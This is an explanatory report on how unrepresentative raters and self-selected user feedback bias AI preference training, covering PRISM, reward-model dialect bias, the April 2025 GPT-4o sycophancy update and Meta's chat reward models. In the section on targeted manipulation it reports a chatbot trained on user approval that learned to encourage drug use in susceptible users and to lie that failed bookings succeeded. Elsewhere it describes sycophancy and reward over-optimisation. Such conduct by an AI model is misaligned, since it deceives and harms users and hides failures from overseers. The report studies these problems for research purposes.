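People who use AI a lot may be more enthusiastic about it in general but harder to please. A developer who relies on thumbs up and down could mistake a change in who responds, or in how demanding they are, for a change in the model. Choices between two answers seem more robust. In 2024, voters rejected both answers more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. But that result concerns which model is better overall, and people could agree on that while disagreeing about what a model should say on religion or politics.

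### How preferences and topics differ between groups

Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts in PRISM into 22 topics and tested whether participants' characteristics predicted what they talked about. After controlling for the type of conversation participants were asked to start, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

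Differences in what groups asked about were modest. In 84% of small clusters of very similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as random sampling would have produced. People from different groups often asked the same things but still disagreed about the answers. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

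Rankings of the models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was seven places higher among participants in Africa, Meta's Llama model of the same size was seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. Some of this is probably noise, because even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. PRISM suggests that differences in the people, topics or incentives could explain this, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

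Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group of raters, picked the model that group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that the whole sample liked less than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people chose models that the whole sample liked slightly more, but non-white participants liked those models less. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

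Better sampling cannot fully solve this, because people want different things. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among four models.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the answers shown to raters limit what they can express, using two dimensions of values from international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other goes from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

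The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries as the dataset. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations. For each request, they chose among a standard answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected, one balanced and one from each end of a dimension. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests.

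People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English all 21 models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The models had a similar but weaker tendency in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The 41% figure calls for some caution because part of the variation between people is likely to be chance. Each person probably saw only about seven requests on each dimension, so someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. This does not affect the finding that the models' answers were narrow.

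Developers commonly produce candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. When the researchers did this, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Even if every rater chose a traditional answer whenever one was available, a model trained to imitate the chosen answers would give a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Recommender logs have the same exposure problem.

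The researchers then asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not name the values.

Researchers tested whether this affects training by using the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: answers sampled independently from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that one model wrote together to be diverse. An AI judge then chose among the answers as a rater who always preferred a particular value. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices from the first two sets beat the original model at expressing that value about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on its choices from the diverse set won roughly 70–90% of the time.

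The simulated raters had a clear preference and always responded, so neither reach nor response can explain the failure. Adding more models didn't help, because their answers were too similar. The size of the improvement is less certain for human raters, who are less single-minded. The same AI judge graded the results, and it had matched human labels on only 86% of test comparisons for one dimension and 78% for the other. But it made the same kinds of mistakes with all three sets, so these mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

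In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, raters saw three answers written to differ and one standard answer.

### Reward models and African American Language

Unequal access to preference data could also affect how a reward model treats the way people write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to translate them from mainstream English into African American Language. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

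All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model correctly favoured a refusal, but it favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the request was in African American Language.

The reward models also scored translated answers lower than the originals, with moderate to large effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a mainstream reply higher than one in the same dialect as the prompt, by 0.34 to 0.85.

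The results for text written by people were much weaker. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs, mostly of social media posts in African American Language and human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the large effect on the first set may therefore come from awkward machine translation. In an earlier evaluation of part of the translation software, speakers of the dialect rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the posts had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot answers, so they were not an ideal test either.

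The researchers suggest that accuracy drops partly because preference data contains little African American Language. A dialect classifier gave the public training data an average score of between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written examples of the dialect. These scores support the claim that the dialect is rare in the training data, but they don't show that its rarity caused the drop. Models whose training data scored 0.07 lost from 2 to 7 points. A more direct test would compare reward models that differ only in how much of the dialect they were trained on, but nobody trained such models.

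Preference data could be the source of the bias for several reasons. Speakers of the dialect may rarely become raters, the candidate answers may almost never use the dialect, or raters may see it and mark it down out of prejudice. If the reason is prejudice, showing the dialect to the same raters more often would make the bias worse. The original language model may also have learned the bias from web text before it was trained on any preference data.

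It is also unclear what speakers of African American Language would want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English might therefore match some of their preferences, but a model that becomes less accurate when they write in the dialect serves them worse.

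### Whether current users are the right people to ask

A company could argue that it builds a chatbot for the people who use it, so their preferences are the right target. This is often reasonable. For example, a company designing a coding assistant can learn little about the assistant's layout from people who never write code. Regular users also know more about what the product can do.

But the argument does not justify most existing preference data, because the raters are often not the users. InstructGPT's contractors read prompts written by OpenAI's customers and had to guess what those customers wanted. Chatbot Arena's voters are users of that site, but a small minority cast a large share of the votes. Even if heavy users should count for more, the number of votes is a poor measure of use, since someone can rely on a chatbot every day without ever rating it.

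Who currently uses a product also depends partly on how well it already works for them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups try a chatbot, and it works for 90% of the first group and 45% of the second. If everyone it fails stops using it, 900 people from the first group and 450 from the second remain. They are all satisfied, so surveying them would reveal no problem, although the chatbot failed 650 people, 550 of them in the second group. Even a company that cares only about profit would want to know about the people who left.

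Some systems also affect people who never use them. If housing office staff use a chatbot to summarise applications, its mistakes harm the applicants. The company's argument works best for a product that affects only its users and has already reached nearly everyone who could benefit from it.

### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the debate about whose preferences to collect overlooks a prior problem, which is that many ratings do not reflect a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, influenced by the wording, or understand a word like "helpful" in different ways. Choosing a representative sample of raters would not fix these problems.

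The evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When a PRISM participant rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. An appendix gives 55% for a set of about 44,000 pairs, perhaps because that set includes different answers to the same prompt, which people might well score differently.

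The clearest test in PluriHarms used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The same person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These inconsistencies can change training labels. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Excluding the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

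The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded ratings were meaningless. The researchers measured inconsistency without repeating prompts, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied overall. A rater who scores every self-harm prompt 100 therefore looks very consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried question from a request for instructions looks less so. Since the less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, excluding them may remove a point of view as well as noise. Demographics predicted little of the inconsistency, which makes it less likely that a filter would remove one social group. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

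Many ratings clearly contain information. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models could predict the choices of raters whose choices they had not been trained on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. Their criticism applies more to value-laden questions, where PRISM and Community Alignment also found the most interesting differences between people.

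Some raters may seem to have no preference only because the answers they see don't include what they want. A rater who wants a religious answer but sees four similar secular ones may choose almost at random, and choose differently the next time, despite having a firm opinion. Testing raters for consistency before widening the range of answers could therefore exclude exactly the people whose preferences are missing from the data.

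A developer could check for unstable ratings by showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, at an extra cost of 5–10%. This would identify many of them without assuming that everyone should rate a whole theme alike. It would not detect raters who consistently understand the question differently, or make up for the absence of people the developer never recruited.

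## Systems trained on feedback from the users who respond

After releasing a chatbot, a developer can collect feedback from its users as well as from recruited raters. Users usually give it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Their feedback is free and comes from people asking their own questions, but most users never give any.

### How many users respond, and why

The best measurements of how often users give feedback come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied a random sample of 372 regular users of Google's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, these programmers had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing about 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). The study sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, a cut-off based on the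 median, so it left out light users.

Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts even less often, on 0.1% of messages. Au (2026) has collected such data for two decades and reports in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources* that response rates are often a fraction of one percent.

A small trial can collect much more feedback per conversation. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a deployment in which 11 participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations. But they had joined a trial, and a company can't expect the same commitment from millions of customers.

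According to Au, people who respond are often upset or excited, while those who are satisfied enough don't respond. Even a thumbs-down is hard to interpret. Researchers asked users what they had meant by one. Some disliked the look of the answer, some were angry at a different product, and some had misread the scale or clicked by accident.

Whether happy or unhappy users are quieter depends partly on what they are doing. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of what programmers typed after each answer. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers suggest that a programmer who gets a bad answer often has to explain what is wrong to get a better one, while one who gets a good answer can go back to work. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the classifier agreed with human judges only 75% of the time.

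Social chat often has no task to finish, so a bored user can stop at any time. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chat characters typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, around the thanks and goodnights. Users who had already left out of boredom would not have reached that point.

The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining about a disappointing service "voice" and leaving it "exit". Exit also affects later feedback, because users who have left can no longer complain. In the Google study, programmers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages in the preceding weeks, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

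### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified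 the shift.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published the weights it used or an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from the other changes.

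OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

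In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that a single default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

Neither account says that the users who rated answers were unrepresentative. It is reasonable to infer this because few people usually rate anything, but OpenAI has published no comparison between raters and other users. Its explanation is mainly that people misjudge answers, approving in the moment of ones that do not serve them well. The A/B test is some evidence for this explanation, because usage data include people who never rate answers. If those data also looked good, flattery initially appealed to more people than just the raters. But OpenAI does not say which of its measures were positive.

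Collecting feedback from more users would help if those who don't respond dislike flattery, but not if most of them enjoy it too. Among other changes, OpenAI planned an opt-in test phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. This could warn of problems earlier, but the feedback would come from another self-selected group.

Data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also suggest that approval in the moment can be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. In the user feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

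These thumbs ratings came from users who chose to respond, so silent users in similar conversations may have been less happy. But a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred riskier answers on artificial prompts, so self-selection among Claude's users is unlikely to fully explain the preference.

### Meta's models of user reactions

Nie and colleagues describe in more detail what goes wrong when developers train on user reactions. At Meta, they built models to predict five reactions to a chat character's message: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up. In a small study, these two largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. The team had trained that main model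 on annotators' comparisons.

However, the team found four biases that made the models of user reactions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

| Pattern in the user data | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Users often skipped rating early clarifying questions and rated the final answer | It favoured long answers over clarifying questions |
| Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common | It favoured flattery |
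| The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between tasks, such as romantic role play and image generation | It could score the task instead of the quality of the answer |
| Users had shown satisfaction or annoyance earlier in the chat | It gave too much weight to the earlier mood and too little to the latest answer |

The first bias comes directly from unequal response. A clarifying question may be what a user needs, but all the positive feedback goes to the answer that follows. The third bias could also change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role play are positive, compared with 60% in image generation. A model can predict these ratings fairly well by recognising romance alone, and a chatbot trained to maximise the predicted ratings could raise its score by becoming romantic.

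The team had also seen problems from optimizing too hard for a reward. For each new version of the chatbot, they measured how often a reward model scored its answers above those of the old version. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. When real users tried it, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%), and the amount of engagement among those who did fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

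Version 12 is weaker evidence about unequal response than the four biases are, because annotators supplied the main reward. But it made the team more cautious about user reactions, which are noisier, so they decided to use the predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers. The chatbot writes several answers to the same message, and the highest-scoring one can become a training example. This limits the damage because the scores are used only to choose among answers the chatbot already gives, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly pushes it to find higher-scoring answers. The bias remains because the most flattering candidate still has an advantage.

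Unlike thumbs ratings, Meta's A/B tests capture the behaviour of users who never rate anything. But the measure of depth counts only people who engage at all. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages a week and another 50 send 2, for an average of 11. If half of the light users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 14, although nobody is writing more. Meta also reports breadth, which includes inactive users and would fall in this case. Neither measure shows whether the conversations helped people.

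### Learning to treat a few users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, directly on users' approval to test what can happen. AI models played the users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. In another, they asked for help with a booking, which failed without their knowledge.

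At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users approve of harmful encouragement. Even when 2% did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart using hints about their character in the background information.

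Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 1,000. It can satisfy the 20 without displeasing the 980, so the susceptible users don't need to be a majority.

This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

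The experiment provides more evidence about flawed judgement than about unequal response, because the researchers did not test what happens if susceptible users are more likely to leave a rating. A representative sample would still contain the 2%, so reweighting the feedback to match the population would not solve the problem. The main limitation is that no real people took part, and real users may be harder to tell apart. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could have more clues than the simulated one did. Paid annotators are usually harder to target individually because the model has no information about who will judge its answer.

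### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when preference training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model.

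In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new rate of agreement is therefore mean(A × e^(βr)) / mean(e^(βr)), where both means are over the original model's answers. Subtracting the old rate, mean(A), gives the theorem:

change in rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / mean(e^(βr))

Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. Comparing their average rewards is enough if training is weak, but when it is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of e^(βr).

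The theorem takes the reward as given, but the reward can change when some users respond more often than others. Suppose 100 users share a false belief. When they compare an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, 60 prefer the correcting answer and 40 prefer the agreeing one. The original model agrees 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 20 to 80. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers are equally good, that all correcting answers are equally good, and that β is 1.

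If everyone responds, agreement wins 40% of comparisons. The standard reward formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by 40/60, and the model's rate of agreement falls from 20% to 14%. If users who prefer agreement are three times as likely to respond, agreement wins two-thirds of comparisons. The original odds then double, and the rate rises from 20% to 33%. With β at 2, the odds double again, and the model agrees half the time. Training on the users who respond therefore makes the model more sycophantic, even though most users want to be corrected.

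Flawed judgement can have the same effect even when everyone responds. If 60 of the 100 users prefer agreement, the rate rises to 27%.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet if the ordinary corrections have a reward of 0, the agreeing answer has a reward of about 0.41 and all ten corrections average 0.50, so weak training would reduce sycophancy.

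Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the rest. This supports the prediction about the direction of the change and also shows that optimising the reward often makes a model more willing to correct people.

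The researchers conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that matches it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies are an example. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but if it is right, getting every user to respond would not remove the bias. Independent raters might reduce it, although they would have to guess more about what the user wanted.

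### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it.

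OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had acted on feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers. These users wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A minority of users therefore influenced products that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI has not disclosed how many subscribers complained or cancelled, so the size of this minority is unclear. The 381 accounts include only people who used the hashtag publicly and in English.

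Lai uses Hirschman's distinction to explain why users protested instead of leaving. Many of them saw GPT-4o as a particular companion that could exist only on OpenAI's service, so moving to a competitor would not have brought it back. Users who were just as unhappy but could easily switch had less reason to campaign.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and the improvements users had asked for were now in place. The protests grew again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) found 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, or about ten per account. Posting peaked around the retirement.

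The 0.1% figure also depends on who had access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, so most people could not choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Subscribers also had to select it, because it was no longer the default. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whatever the user had selected, which made GPT-4o less useful to people who wanted it for emotional support.

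None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim that the vast majority of use had shifted to newer models. But the 0.1% figure cannot show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if everyone had been offered it, or how much the remaining users would lose. OpenAI did not specify which users it was counting, but 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week by late 2025 would be 800,000 people.

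### What a minority's complaint can reveal

A product can fail a small group almost completely while its average results look good. Meta's chat characters, for example, sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. On a set of difficult test cases, they used the wrong language 75% of the time. If Hindi speakers made up 2% of users, failing every one of them would lower the overall success rate by at most two percentage points. The reward model also favoured English replies to Hindi messages. Nie and colleagues traced the problem through failures in real conversations and collected new comparisons to correct the reward model. Together with other new training data, these comparisons reduced the error rate on the test set to 1.5%.

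The expert testers of the April 2025 update were also a minority, and they had only a sense that something was wrong. The A/B test collected data from many more people, but the testers were right. OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

A complaint can show that a problem exists and, unlike a thumbs-down, explain what it is. The number of complaints is much less informative because it depends on how many people know where to complain and how determined they are. Ten posts may all come from one person. Rather than count complaints, a developer can treat one as a reason to investigate and then measure the problem separately, which is fairly easy for replies in the wrong language.

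Need is harder to judge for GPT-4o, because people disagree about what would benefit its users. Wu found that, of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. OpenAI had likewise described a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. In Bradshaw's terms, the protesters expressed a felt need, while OpenAI applied a normative standard.

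Both sides could be partly right, since depending on a chatbot and suddenly losing it may both be bad for someone. The complaints could therefore justify help with the transition and more than the two weeks or so of notice that OpenAI gave in 2026, without showing that OpenAI should keep the model indefinitely.

Listening to complaints does not help the minority of users who are harmed but see nothing to complain about. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At the second rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 in which users show such signs. Some of these users may give a thumbs-up to conversations that harm them.

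## Ways to detect the problem in an alignment dataset

The easiest check is to count how many labels each person supplied. It needs only a stable identifier for each contributor, and it shows whether a few people could be setting the labels for everyone.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. At a large American hospital system, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 appointments, but only 55 of them left written comments. One physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, almost a third.

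The effective number of contributors, which is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares, can summarise such a spread. It would be 55 if the 55 physicians had each written the same number of comments. Here it is at most about 9, the value it would have if the other 54 physicians had split the remaining comments equally.

The imbalance affected the findings. When the researchers sorted the safety-related comments by topic, missing details about sleep disorders came second, with 17% of the comments. Most of these seem to have come from one sleep specialist. The software may well have made those mistakes, but the size of the topic doesn't show that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. A team can look for such effects by repeating its analysis with a cap on the number of labels from each person.

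This check gives no information about people who supplied no labels. The 415 physicians who never commented may have had no problems, or may have corrected the notes themselves.

### Response rates across topics, languages and groups

To calculate response rates, a team needs a log of the topic and language of every answer, including unrated ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in English and 10,000 in Hindi, and users rate 1% of the English answers and 0.2% of the Hindi ones. The dataset then contains 100 English ratings and 20 Hindi ones, so English speakers' tastes count five times as much although both groups use the chatbot equally.

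Uneven rates are more harmful if the dataset counts missing labels as negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the medical version of this problem, called *disparate censorship*. Doctors test some groups less often than others, and the records count everyone without a test as healthy. For example, women get too few tests for heart disease, so a model trained on the records may recommend testing them less often than men.

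Meta's heart reactions could have the same problem, because the researchers labelled every reply without a heart as 0. Suppose two groups of users each love 80% of the replies they get, but the first group leaves a heart on 2% of the replies it loves and the second on 1%. The dataset would record a success rate of 1.6% for the first group and 0.8% for the second.

Uneven feedback rates are a warning sign of bias but don't prove it. If the chatbot's Hindi answers are worse, Hindi speakers should complain more often. People may also respond more to serious problems than to trivial ones, which makes their feedback more useful.

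Equal rates do not show that a dataset is safe. In the earlier thumbs example, two languages could have identical counts of thumbs up and thumbs down even though the chatbot's answers are much better in one. The rates also leave out anyone who could not use the chatbot at all.

### Whether the feedback tool causes the gap

When response rates differ, the team should try its own feedback tool on every device and in every language it supports. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with eBay, and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The rest almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

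Some products accepted positive and negative feedback on their website but only negative feedback in their mobile app, and others accepted none in the app. If a team pooled this feedback, people who use only the app would either seem to dislike everything or be missing from the data. Preset lists of complaints always included output quality, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

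The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems through a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs rating to report an unhelpful answer, but when the problem seemed serious or technical, some looked instead for a reporting menu or customer support. A dataset built only from thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of the worst failures, even if users reported them elsewhere. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest output or the whole feature, so two identical votes may mean different things.

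Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option and suggest collecting demographic information about people who give feedback, which can help control for bias in the sample. That information is useful only if the team has the same information about users who don't give feedback.

The study did not measure how much any of these design faults changed response rates. It covered only free products in English, and its 13 participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors, although the other two ran the user tests.

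### Comparing the label with an outside measure of need

None of these checks shows whether a label tracks what people need. For that, the team needs a separate measure, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of health costs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI before its release, set three conditions for one:

- It must not depend on the training label, or on the inputs used to construct that label.
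- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of services.
- It must come from outside the model's training pipeline.

Their examples of valid measures include nurses' ratings of how ill patients are and deaths after discharge, taken from external records. They reject the training label and any feature the model already uses. They also reject later use of services, because it can be affected by the same access barriers the audit is meant to detect.

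The framework then tests whether the model's scores rank people in roughly the same order as the outside measure, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70. It also subtracts each group's average need from its average score and flags a gap of more than 0.10 in either direction. In the clinic example, a model trained on the files gives an average score of 0.16 to group A and 0.08 to group B, although the true rate of need in both groups is 0.20. The gaps are −0.04 and −0.12, so the framework would flag group B.

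Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the result as diagnostic rather than pass-or-fail because it can change with the measure of need. If two measures disagree, they want the team to find a better one before drawing conclusions. This is reasonable when the measures are doubtful, but a team with a good measure and a large gap has enough reason to change the label.

For a language model, the best measure depends on the task:

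| Task | Possible outside measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Whether the code passes tests that the model never saw | The tests may not cover what the user wanted |
| Helping with a benefits application | Whether an eligible applicant received the benefit | The agency may treat groups differently |
| Answering medical questions | Clinicians' ratings of randomly drawn conversations | Clinicians cannot see what the user did next |

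Return visits are a poor choice because they measure use of the service. A score from a reward model trained on the same thumbs ratings is also a poor choice, because it isn't independent of them. Google's coding study found that the tone of a user's next message is available for many more answers than thumbs ratings are. However, this measure misses users who give up and don't send another message.

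Experts should review a random sample of conversations from the full log without seeing the users' ratings. The team can sample extra conversations from small language groups, as long as it weights each group by its true share of the log when calculating an overall figure.

An AI model can extend this kind of review to far more conversations. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on four-level scales from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a fairly loose standard with only four levels. The screening model discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating.

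Such a review can find problems that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings hide, but it still misses some. Sharma's team looked for signs that users had regretted acting on Claude's advice, and pointed out that someone who regrets it may never return to say so. They therefore regard their estimates of actual harm as a likely lower bound.

### Asking a random sample of users

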